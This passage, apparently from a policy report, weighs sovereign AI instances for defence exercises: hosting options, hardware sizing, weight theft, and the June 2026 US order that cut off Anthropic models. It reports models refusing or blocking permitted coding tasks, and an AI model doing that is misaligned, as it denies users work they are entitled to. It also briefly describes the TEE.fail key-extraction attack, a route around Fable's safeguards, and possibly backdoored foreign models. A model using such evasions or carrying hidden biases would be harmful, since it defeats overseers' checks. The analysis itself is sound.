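| | Domestic cloud region | Locally operated sovereign cloud | Air-gapped deployment | Full possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | In the host country | In the host country | In the host country, off all outside networks | In the host country |
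| Operator | Foreign cloud company | Domestic company | Government or cleared contractor | Government or cleared contractor |
| Weights | Developer | Developer, or a locked copy with the operator | Locked copy on site | Government, in usable form |
| Keys | Cloud company or customer | Domestic operator or customer | Customer | Government |
| Updates | Sent automatically from abroad | Written abroad, installed locally | Carried in by hand | Government chooses what to install |
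| Courts | Host's and supplier's | Mainly the host's | Mainly the host's | Host's |

Saudi Arabia's two deals of May 2025 fit the less isolated classes, although the buyer was the state-owned company HUMAIN rather than a ministry. The "AI Zone" Amazon would run is a domestic cloud region, and the datacenters HUMAIN would operate itself are closer to a locally operated sovereign cloud. In the European version of that class, a domestic company runs an American company's cloud software. For example, Bleu, owned by the French firms Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software.

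Most countries lack even a domestic cloud region. IFP cites a count of only 33 countries with any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. It argues that American-operated machines inside the border would satisfy the main sovereignty demands of most of the others, because they would meet data-residency laws and give regulators something to inspect. That may be right for a health ministry, but it is less convincing for a defence ministry that fears being cut off.

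In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract to supply an air-gapped cloud to NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which will use it for classified work. The centre is in Bydgoszcz, Poland, and studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Google had won a similar contract with the British Ministry of Defence some months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

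Google Cloud promised that the data would stay under the direct control of NATO's communications agency and within "NATO's sovereign territory". NATO has no territory of its own, so the promise must mean the territory of some member state. A member that wanted its exercise data kept within its own borders would need a more exact clause. The announcement also leaves three of the six questions unanswered, those on weights, keys and updates.

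France has come closest to full possession. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry awarded the French developer Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement under which the models can run on the ministry's premises or in a private cloud, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The ministry's AI agency, which oversees the agreement, had signed a preliminary memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, the ministry announced at the time.

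The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports Mistral's statement that its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models, or train them further, on defence data. It is unclear from the statement whether the ministry may keep the weights after three years. This matters mainly for the fine-tuned versions, because Mistral has published the weights of many of its other models and anyone can download them. A ministry in France's position should get a written right to keep the fine-tuned versions. Because the developer, the hardware and the courts are all French, a dispute would at least stay inside one legal system.

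A government can use different classes for different systems. Singapore, for example, runs more than 70 percent of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds and keeps sensitive work at a national supercomputing centre, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026).

### Cases that test the definition

The NATO contract raises the possibility of running a foreign model in an air-gapped domestic room. Breaking Defense reported that Google's air-gapped cloud includes Gemini, its own AI model. IFP cites the same product as an example of a developer hosting a model on the customer's site while limiting the customer's access to the weights. The user's secrets are fairly safe in such a room because Google can't see the requests. Google also can't switch the machine off over a network.

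Google would still control the model itself. If the software needs a periodic licence file, the supplier can let the licence expire. If the model refuses certain requests, the host can't retrain it, which is awkward in a cyber-defence drill where one team plays the attacker. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of its own model, gives some idea of how often this might happen. On 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked ten, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback. Those were the ordinary commercial versions, and a defence contract could loosen the limits, but only if the developer agreed. The room is therefore a sovereign secure instance with strong isolation but incomplete control.

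A government that runs a national model in a rented foreign cloud has the opposite weakness, because it controls the model but not the hardware. Suppose the South Korean army rented chips from an American company to run A.X K1, the Korean model whose weights fit on a portable drive. Nobody could take the model away, and the army could retrain it as it liked. But the company could end the service at any time, and the army couldn't run the model again until it found other chips. This arrangement fails the definition, which requires domestic hardware under a stated degree of government control. The army could easily fix this by buying one rack of its own and copying the weights across, whereas a government with a locked foreign model can't fix its problem by buying hardware.

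The hardest case is the digital embassy, a datacenter abroad that operates under the owner state's law. Estonia created the model with its protected servers in Luxembourg. The country had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted its records to survive if systems at home failed. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

Estonia and Luxembourg used a treaty, while Bahrain passed a domestic law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own rules to designated cloud facilities, with case-by-case approval. A Saudi draft law would create three kinds of hub. In a private hub, only the guest country's law would apply. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run work under the guest country's law, and a virtual hub would do the same for foreign work in a shared facility. A host can set up a scheme under domestic law faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but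 its legislature can also repeal that law. The World Economic Forum describes the Bahraini and Saudi models as arrangements for non-sensitive data.

An embassy with an AI cluster could meet five of the six tests, because the owner state could operate the machines, hold the weights and keys, choose the updates and keep its own courts in charge. It would fail only on location, but that excludes it from the definition. The exclusion makes practical sense because the host still supplies the electricity, and the owner reaches its machines through cables that an enemy could cut. A country could not rehearse the loss of its undersea cables on machines abroad. The embassy would still be a good backup for a domestic instance, because its copy would survive if missiles destroyed the domestic site. The Forum also suggests guaranteeing that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace the guest,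 which would matter if both countries faced the same crisis.

### How many racks 500 people need

An instance needs enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to answer all its users at once. Calculating how large it must be requires a model of known size, and the leading American developers do not publish the sizes of theirs. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a reasonable stand-in. In Moonshot's own tests, it was close to that month's best American models in several kinds of coding, but clearly behind Claude Fable 5 on a set of very hard exam questions.

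The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes for each. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in 4 bits, plus a little shared scaling information that brings the average to 4.25 bits. The weights therefore take 2.8 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte, or about 1,490 gigabytes (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). The real file is about 1,560 gigabytes because Moonshot left some parts at higher precision. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six can hold the weights.

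The chips also need working memory for each conversation. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores data about earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing them for each new one. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a chip research firm's profile of the model, lists the dimensions of its layers. Of the 93 layers, 24 store 576 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 28 kilobytes per token, or 2.8 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The other layers store a summary of fixed size, which adds a few hundred megabytes.

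500 people with very long conversations would need about 3 gigabytes each, or 1,500 gigabytes in total. The weights and working memory together come to about 3,060 gigabytes, which requires 11 GB300 chips. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, with 20,700 gigabytes of memory per rack. The weights of a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored the same way, would use only about a quarter of a rack's memory.

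The number of racks needed to serve users at a given speed is the number of users times the tokens per second each needs, divided by the tokens per second a rack can produce. If all 500 users are waiting for an answer at once and each gets 30 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people read, the demand is 15,000 tokens a second.

Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack can serve 57.5 AI agents per chip at 30 tokens a second each. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The rack can therefore serve 4,140 agents and produce up to 124,200 tokens a second, so the exercise would use 12 percent of its capacity. The test model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is smaller than K3, and Nvidia tuned the software itself. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, gives the speed at the slowest service level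 as 20 tokens a second rather than 30. At that speed the rack would produce up to 82,800 tokens a second, and the exercise would still use less than a fifth of its capacity.

So one rack is enough, though a prudent ministry would buy a second in case the first broke down. At Ibarra and colleagues' estimate of $2.36 per chip-hour for an owner-operator, a rack would cost about $1.5 million a year, including electricity and the building. That excludes guards and security-cleared engineers, who could easily cost more than the rack.

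Smaller machines are enough to serve fewer people. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports running K3's successor, whose file is the same size, on a single server with eight chips, although Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3. Chinese companies already sell ready-made boxes with open models installed, and IFP wants the United States to offer air-gapped ones. One Chinese box that IFP examined had 16 chips with 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, 24 gigabytes too little to load K3.

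### When each person runs many agents

In a more demanding exercise, each of the 500 people might direct 20 agents, with one watching a simulated power grid, another drafting orders and several probing a practice network for weaknesses. That makes 10,000 simultaneous sessions. Agents also put more load on the hardware than people do, because they don't pause to read and they resend long records of their earlier steps with each request. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input.

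By Nvidia's figure, 10,000 agents need 2.4 racks, which rounds up to three. K3 may need many more. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured 8,047 tokens a second per GB300 chip on recorded coding sessions, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. The total includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so dividing it by 50 would not give the number of users per chip. If each agent sends 27,000 tokens and receives 400 every 12 seconds, including time to write the answer, run a tool and wait, it accounts for about 2,300 tokens a second. On those assumptions, a chip serves roughly 3.5 agents and a rack about 250.

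The two rates differ by a factor of 16. K3 is the larger model, it ran at a higher speed, and SemiAnalysis used community software rather than Nvidia's own tuning. The conversion also assumes that the measured total includes text cached from an earlier step. If it does not, a rack could serve more than 250 agents. The table uses the two rates as its favourable and cautious cases. For power, it uses 2 kilowatts per chip with everything included, or 0.144 megawatts per rack, which is the rate implied for the first buildings of Stargate UAE.

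| Exercise | Sessions at once | Racks, favourable | Racks, cautious | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, one session each | 500 | 1 | 2 | 0.14–0.29 |
| 500 people, 20 agents each | 10,000 | 3 | 40 | 0.43–5.8 |
| 500 people, 100 agents each | 50,000 | 13 | 200 | 1.9–29 |

Nvidia's published rate of 61,400 agents per megawatt would give much lower power figures because, according to Artificial Analysis, it covers only the electricity the graphics chips draw and leaves out the other processors, the networking and the cooling. The rate works out to about 0.94 kilowatts per chip, so a planner who used it would order less than half the power the room needs.

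One rack needs about a two-thousandth of the 300 megawatts that Colossus needed in March 2025. The exercise would need at most 2 percent of that power with 20 agents per person, and about 10 percent with 100 agents per person in the cautious case. Any new training site is likely to be larger than Colossus was, so these percentages would be even smaller.

Newer chips will shrink the instance, though by less than Nvidia advertises. Nvidia previewed its next system, Vera Rubin, as having up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second. Ibarra and colleagues compared the two on an older model and found about twice the throughput per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second. The gap widens at higher speeds because the older chips are then close to their limit. An exercise that needs only 30 to 50 tokens a second per user can expect to use about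 half as much power.

A security ministry could therefore have its instance in a secure room at an existing base, or at most in a small datacenter, no matter where the project trains its models, so the demand for an instance gives a project almost no reason to move a training site. Ministries with bigger plans would need more hardware. Retraining a model on defence data takes far more memory than running it, and an instance sized for an exercise would be too small for a whole ministry in wartime. If 200,000 staff each had one session open at once, they would need 49 racks (7 megawatts) in the favourable case and 800 racks (115 megawatts) in the cautious one.

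### Another copy to steal

Every instance contains a copy of the weights, and a thief needs only one. If each site had a 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one theft. If one of the ten were careless and had a 5 percent chance, the total would rise to 13 percent. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has a long enough record of thefts to estimate real ones, but they show why a developer would worry about the weakest member of a coalition. A theft is also permanent, because the owner can't recall the file and the thief can run it on any suitable chips.

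The objection doesn't apply to models like K3, whose weights are already public. With such a model, the ministry needs to protect only its own prompts, exercise results and fine-tuned versions. The objection is weaker for a commercial model that its developer already serves from dozens of datacenters, where one more well-guarded copy adds little risk. It applies fully to a closed frontier model that a project keeps in a few places.

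Physical security and isolation solve part of the problem. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, an intruder could copy K3's 1,560 gigabytes in about three and a half hours. An air gap prevents this, but an employee could still carry the files out on a portable drive, so the site also needs searches at the door, locked ports, and a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone opens a rack. IFP proposes that exporters submit plans for such measures, and that American officials have the right to audit overseas sites that receive large numbers of advanced chips. A defence ministry might well refuse to let foreign auditors into a site it uses for war games.

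Secure hardware makes a stolen disk less useful because the model weights on it are encrypted. The machine decrypts them only after checking that it is running approved software. Some designs also erase the keys when someone opens the case.

Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use. The processor sets aside a sealed area and encrypts anything that leaves it for the main memory, so the operator sees only scrambled data. Before sending anything secret, the owner asks the machine for a report on the software running inside. The processor signs the report with a key built into the chip. If the signature and the software are correct, the owner releases the key that decrypts the data or the weights.

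The method lets a ministry that rents from a foreign cloud hide its requests from the operator, and lets a developer hide its weights from a ministry that runs the model in its own building. IFP recommends it for both purposes, including to let governments test a closed American model on their own premises without seeing the weights. The method does not protect a government against a cut-off, because the American company would keep control over how much computing the customer gets. IFP presents that control as a selling point.

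Confidential computing is also weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are genuine. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including one with Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD do not claim to defend against physical attacks of this kind. A host government has its instance in its own building for years, and it has laboratories and intelligence services. Confidential computing would stop a curious administrator, but it would probably only delay a determined government.

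Developers' public security policies give little guidance on sending model weights abroad. In 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied the required security to how dangerous a model's abilities were, without setting rules for particular countries. The standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. A foreign host government could be both. Under a policy like that, a developer that places weights in another state's secure facility relies more on its relations with that state than on the facility's security measures.

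American law might have been stricter if the Trump administration had kept the Diffusion framework, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries.

A project could give isolated instances a model that is several months old, so that a stolen copy would be worth less. The older model may be good enough for a war game or a cyber drill. The project could also split the weights among members so that nobody held a complete copy, but then no member could run the model alone in a crisis. If a ministry insists on a complete copy of the newest model, its partners have to trust its guards, its engineers and its next government.

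## Why governments want their own instance for national-security exercises

No government appears to have publicly asked for an AI system specifically for exercises. France and NATO bought isolated systems for military work in general, and politicians who call for "sovereign AI" usually want it for hospitals, power grids and companies as well as defence. The case for an exercise instance has to rest on how armed forces already rehearse with AI, and on the American government cutting foreigners off from two of the best models in June 2026. The hardware is cheap, since one rack of chips would serve an exercise of 500 people. It is less clear whether each government needs that rack on its own soil or could use one in a country it trusts.

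### War games

In a war game, players act as commanders in an imagined conflict. Officers usually call the home side blue and the adversary red. Each side chooses its moves using only the information its forces would have, and umpires decide what happens. The players then hold an after-action review, using the record of the game to find out where the plan failed.

A language model can take any of these parts. In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and react to events on their own (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The agents would play against each other, or against or alongside people. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis division, said it planned to use the same AI tools for both red and blue. He also hoped that personas of individual commanders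 might help simulate the fog of war, which he said planners did not really know how to represent.

Some systems are further along than these plans. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that in October 2026 US Marines and members of other services were preparing for "Mindgame", a tournament against an AI-controlled adversary with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Players would also get a language model to help them review their games. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)* (2026), from the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, lists an $80 million award to CodeMetal for a system called WarMatrix. The next instalment, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (2026), includes an article advising readers not to expect quick progress.

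### Cyber drills and crisis simulations

In a cyber-defence drill, organisers build an imitation of a real network, such as a power company's, and a red team attacks it. Blue teams try to find the intruders and keep the services running. NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia runs a large annual drill called Locked Shields. An AI model can write attack code for the red team, or read logs and suggest repairs for the blue teams.

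Much less public evidence exists about models in ministries' cyber drills than in war games. The nearest public test is a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025. Fully automated systems searched software for flaws the organisers had planted, and together they found 54 of them and repaired 43.

Crisis simulations test political decisions. At the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Hamburg, 16 people, including former senior German and NATO officials, simulated a Russian move against Lithuania. Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026) reports that in the game, Russian troops crossed NATO territory unchallenged for three days and took the city of Marijampole. Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, played Vladimir Putin. The players were all human, so repeating the game would mean reassembling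 them. A model could play Putin a hundred times overnight, and a defence ministry could count how often the alliance failed to respond.

Whether the model would play him well is doubtful. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which pits three frontier models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, reviews an earlier comparison of models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was worded. They also failed to adjust much to different kinds of opponent, which is a serious defect in a stand-in for a particular foreign leader. League and Dawson ran a game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute, and the title of their article is frank about the result: *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don’t Know. We Should Find Out.* (2026)

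Models also differ from one another. *AI Arms and Influence* describes a 2025 study in which Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models in a repeated game where each player can cooperate or cheat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. If a ministry tested its deterrent against only one of these, the results might reflect the model more than the deterrent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests whether models' military choices vary with the region of the conflict, which would be another source of error.

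A careful ministry would therefore run the same game on several models and keep each version unchanged from year to year. If the supplier updates a model between games, the ministry can't tell whether red behaved differently because of the update or because blue's plan had improved. A government with its own copies can keep using an old version for as long as it likes, even after the supplier retires it for cloud customers.

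### What an exercise gives away

A leak of 29 secret Russian files from 2008 to 2014 is the best public example of what exercise papers reveal. The files included war-game scenarios and presentations for naval officers. The Irish Times (2024), carrying the Financial Times' story, reported that they put the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons lower than Russia had publicly admitted. The criteria included an enemy landing on Russian territory and the loss of three airfields or of three or more cruisers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Nuclear Strike Threshold Lower Than Publicly Stated* (2024). The files also included a scenario for an invasion by China, which Russia probably would not have wanted China to read.

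Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, warned against reading too much into the leaked Russian military files. In the Financial Times' *Leaked Russian military files reveal criteria for nuclear strike* (2024), he said that the papers were meant to train units to keep a nuclear option available, and that using it would be a political decision. An adversary who obtains such files gains valuable information about what the forces prepare for, but doesn't learn what the president will do.

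Exercises can also reveal plans for a particular operation. American officers ran eight tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, as Halstead recounts in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*. Ukrainian officials later judged the games a failure because they did not reflect how the war was being fought, although some war-gamers dispute that. Russia would still have learned which attacks Ukraine was considering if it had obtained a record of the games. Russian commanders have themselves rehearsed wars against NATO and Japan in secret computer simulations, some with more than 1,000 participants, according to a Dossier Center investigation summarised in Ground News' *Russia Rehearsed Wars Against NATO in Secret Simulations Since 2017*.

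A game played with a language model leaves a fuller record than one played on paper. If 500 participants each ask 40 questions a day for five days, the log contains 100,000 questions, each with a time and a user. A spy could learn from the questions alone. An officer who asks how long a port can operate without its main transformer reveals that the ministry considers the transformer a target and doesn't know the answer. Several questions about evacuating one city and none about another would also be informative.

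Cyber drills may produce the most dangerous records of any exercise. If the simulated network runs the same software as the ministry's real one, a capable model will find real flaws in it, and anyone who obtains the log could use those flaws to break into the ministry's network until someone fixes them.

### Keeping the questions secret

The secrecy argument has three premises: a model's operator, or a government with power over the operator, can see what the players type; their questions reveal plans and weaknesses; and whoever sees the questions may use them against the country or lose them to someone who will. If all three hold, the ministry should use a system that no outsider can read.

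The second premise holds, and the first is true of many ordinary commercial services. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A military contract could set different terms, but under the ordinary ones an American company would hold the full log of a five-day exercise for a month, during which a court could order its disclosure or an intruder could steal it.

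The third premise has less support. Abecassis and colleagues warn that frontier states could copy sensitive data that other countries exchange with their models and use it for economic or political advantage. This is a reasonable fear about intelligence services in general, but the paper documents no case involving an ally's exercise. Defence ministries don't usually wait for such a case, because they might never learn that their data had been copied.

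One cheaper precaution is for players to change the names of countries and units, which may be enough for a discussion of sanctions. This is less useful for a military game, because an analyst who sees the distances, the number of tanks and the depth of the harbour can soon work out where the game is set.

One objection to separate national instances is that allies already share some of their most secret facilities. Australia and the United States jointly run Pine Gap, an intelligence base near Alice Springs, and NATO's training centre in Poland has bought an air-gapped cloud for the whole alliance. A multinational compute project could keep one isolated system in one member state and let the other members book time on it. This would work well for rehearsing shared plans, because the partners already know them.

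A shared instance would not work for exercises about the partners themselves. Nolan (2026) recalls in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the United States has demanded that Denmark surrender Greenland. Danish officials could hardly rehearse their response on a machine that American staff help to run. A government rehearsing the Hamburg scenario might also want to consider privately whether it would send troops to Lithuania, since even a record of its hesitation would alarm the Lithuanians.

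The secrecy argument therefore supports a small national system for a few exercises and a shared one for the rest. It requires only that the government control the room housing the national system, which could be in an embassy abroad. But a single rack fits easily in a basement in the government's own country, so there is little reason to put it elsewhere.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Advocates of assured access argue that a foreign supplier, or its government, can cut or slow a service and might do so in a crisis. They also argue that forces perform better with tools they have practised on, so a ministry should rehearse on a system that will still be available when fighting starts.

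Until June 2026 the first premise was mostly hypothetical for AI models. That month Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5. It had restricted Mythos to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic would need individual licences to make exceptions and faced penalties if it disobeyed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

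Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way around Fable's safeguards, and considered the problem minor. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

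Foreign governments and their cyber defenders were among those cut off. After weeks of negotiation, the EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) describes a programme in which 200 institutions in 15 countries had been testing an earlier version, Mythos Preview, for vulnerabilities. Many of them probably kept their access, because Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere.

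Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption from the ban. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). Washington considered the model unsafe in any foreign hands, so from the official's point of view it made no sense to reopen it to Britain. Allies concluded that their alliance carried no weight in the decision.

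On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still arranging Mythos access for partners abroad.

### How allied governments reacted

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, linked the shutdown to defence most directly. He said forces were already using the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security, and that AI capability was now the central question for national defence. At the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron said his country would not buy models from companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", as DW reported in *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of depending on one provider to the 2008 financial crisis.

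On 16 June, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology and that its domestic intelligence agency had chosen another French supplier (Kim 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Both decisions must have been in preparation before the shutdown, since choosing an intelligence contractor takes longer than a weekend. The European Commission said the incident was further evidence that the EU needed technological autonomy (Jones 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*).

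Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, came closest to proposing a multinational compute project. He wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. But the politicians who reacted were asking for models, chips and datacenters for the whole economy, and none is on record asking for a system to run national-security exercises on.

In the United States, critics argued that the order defeated the government's policy. Kerry (2026) pointed out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that Washington had been urging other countries to build on American AI. Chatham House added that keeping the best cyber-defence tools from allies would not better prepare the United States for a shared emergency.

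### How far the case supports assured access

The shutdown shows that the American government can make a model unavailable within hours and will refuse an exception to its closest allies. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a military crisis. Fable had been public for only a few days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and those that did could go back to the model they had used the week before. There is no public report that the 19-day outage interrupted an allied exercise or operation.

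The next shutdown could be worse for foreigners. American users lost access this time only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else, and American companies joined the pressure to end the shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. With such controls, Washington could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer Americans would object. American organisations regained access first this time, and foreign ones would probably have to wait behind them in a real emergency too.

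Suppliers can also limit access without being ordered to. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards three months earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency finally began testing Mythos 5 that month, but still had no access to 5.1. Neither body lost a service it was paying for.

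The third premise, that forces should practise with what they will have, is sound, but it counts against an exercise-only instance. AI is already part of American operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). An ally that expects to fight with a service like that should rehearse with it, because practising on a different model in an isolated instance would teach its officers the wrong habits.

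The premise therefore supports a national instance only if the ministry plans to keep using it in wartime, in which case one rack is too small for a large ministry. Every force can also run a much cheaper exercise by switching the model off halfway through a war game and seeing how the staff manage without it.

### Foreign orders and ageing copies

Hosting a model on domestic hardware does not by itself protect access to it from a foreign order. The June order applied by nationality, so French users would have lost access to an Anthropic model in a Paris cloud region just as quickly as to one in Virginia. An air-gapped copy that needed no periodic licence would have kept running, because Anthropic could not have disabled it remotely.

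American law might make such a copy harder to obtain. Export lawyers doubted that the June order was legal because users reach a hosted model remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. That doubt doesn't apply when a company ships the weights abroad on a disk. A government that wants an American model on its own hardware should therefore expect to negotiate for it before a crisis, and should make sure the licence lets it keep running the copy.

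An isolated copy also goes out of date. If the ministry receives a new version by courier every six months, its model is on average three months older than it would be with immediate updates, plus the time staff spend on testing. This hardly matters for most war games, and a stable version makes results easier to compare. But in a cyber drill, the red team should be as capable as the attackers the country will really face, and a blue team that beats an outdated model may be badly overconfident.

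Assured access is the strongest argument for a site in each country, because an enemy can cut undersea cables and an ally that hosts a shared site may need the machines for itself if it is attacked. Countries with secure land links to a trusted neighbour could still share a site, provided that each held its own copy of the weights and could move it to other hardware. Island states therefore have a stronger case for a domestic site than Belgium or Luxembourg does.

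### Who decides what the model may do

A ministry may have secure, reliable access to a model and still be unable to use it as it wants. The argument from freedom of use is that suppliers forbid some military tasks that realistic exercises include, and can change their rules, so a government needs a model whose rules it sets itself.

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label, and the two went to court. On 5 June, according to Chatham House, the Trump administration directed federal bodies to drop any AI supplier whose terms restrict official use of its products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever". But according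 to reports cited by Chatham House, the company's engineers were still helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in cyber operations.

Neither ban would obstruct a typical war game, because the drones and their targets are simulated, though a cautious supplier might read its terms more broadly. In the dispute, the American government could not negotiate the terms it wanted, even though it is a huge customer with legal authority over the company. The Danish or Portuguese defence ministry would have far less bargaining power. An ally might benefit if American pressure leads suppliers to drop their limits for everyone, but the June directive covers only American agencies.

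A supplier's rules are most likely to interfere with cyber drills, because the red team has to carry out attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards, which cover areas including cybersecurity, too broad. The supplier could provide a less restricted version, as Anthropic did for the trusted partners who got Mythos, but it would then decide whom to trust.

Published weights don't always free a ministry from these rules. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, prohibits most military applications. Meta has made exceptions for the American government and some allies, but they still depend on the company's permission. According to CNAS, Llama is the base model for 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base. Some governments may therefore have a "sovereign" model that their own armed forces need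 Meta's consent to use.

Where a model runs has almost no effect on what a government can use it for. A locked American model will refuse the same requests in a secure datacenter in Lisbon as in Virginia, while a model with a permissive licence will run anywhere. To control how it uses a model, a government needs either weights it can use freely or a contract that lists the permitted tasks and forbids the supplier to narrow the list before the contract expires. If a multinational project trained its own model, its members would also have to agree on the permitted uses, and some may object to any military use.

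### Would a downloaded model be enough?

A government can already avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. Nobody can withdraw the downloaded file, and running it on an isolated machine keeps the government's questions private. During the June shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders noted in an open letter that the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 remained freely available, including to the people the order was supposed to stop.

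Abecassis and colleagues think that defence planners should not depend on open-weight models. They estimate that these models trail closed ones by only three months in some capabilities but by more than six months overall. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as the models get more dangerous. If that happens, the copies governments already have will keep working but will fall further behind closed models every year.

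Many of the best open models are Chinese. On a sealed machine, a Chinese model can't send data to Beijing, but it might have been trained to give slightly bad advice about Taiwan, and testers would struggle to prove otherwise. A Western ministry might reasonably use it to play the adversary and give its own side a model from Mistral. Running several models side by side would also reveal when one gave unusual advice.

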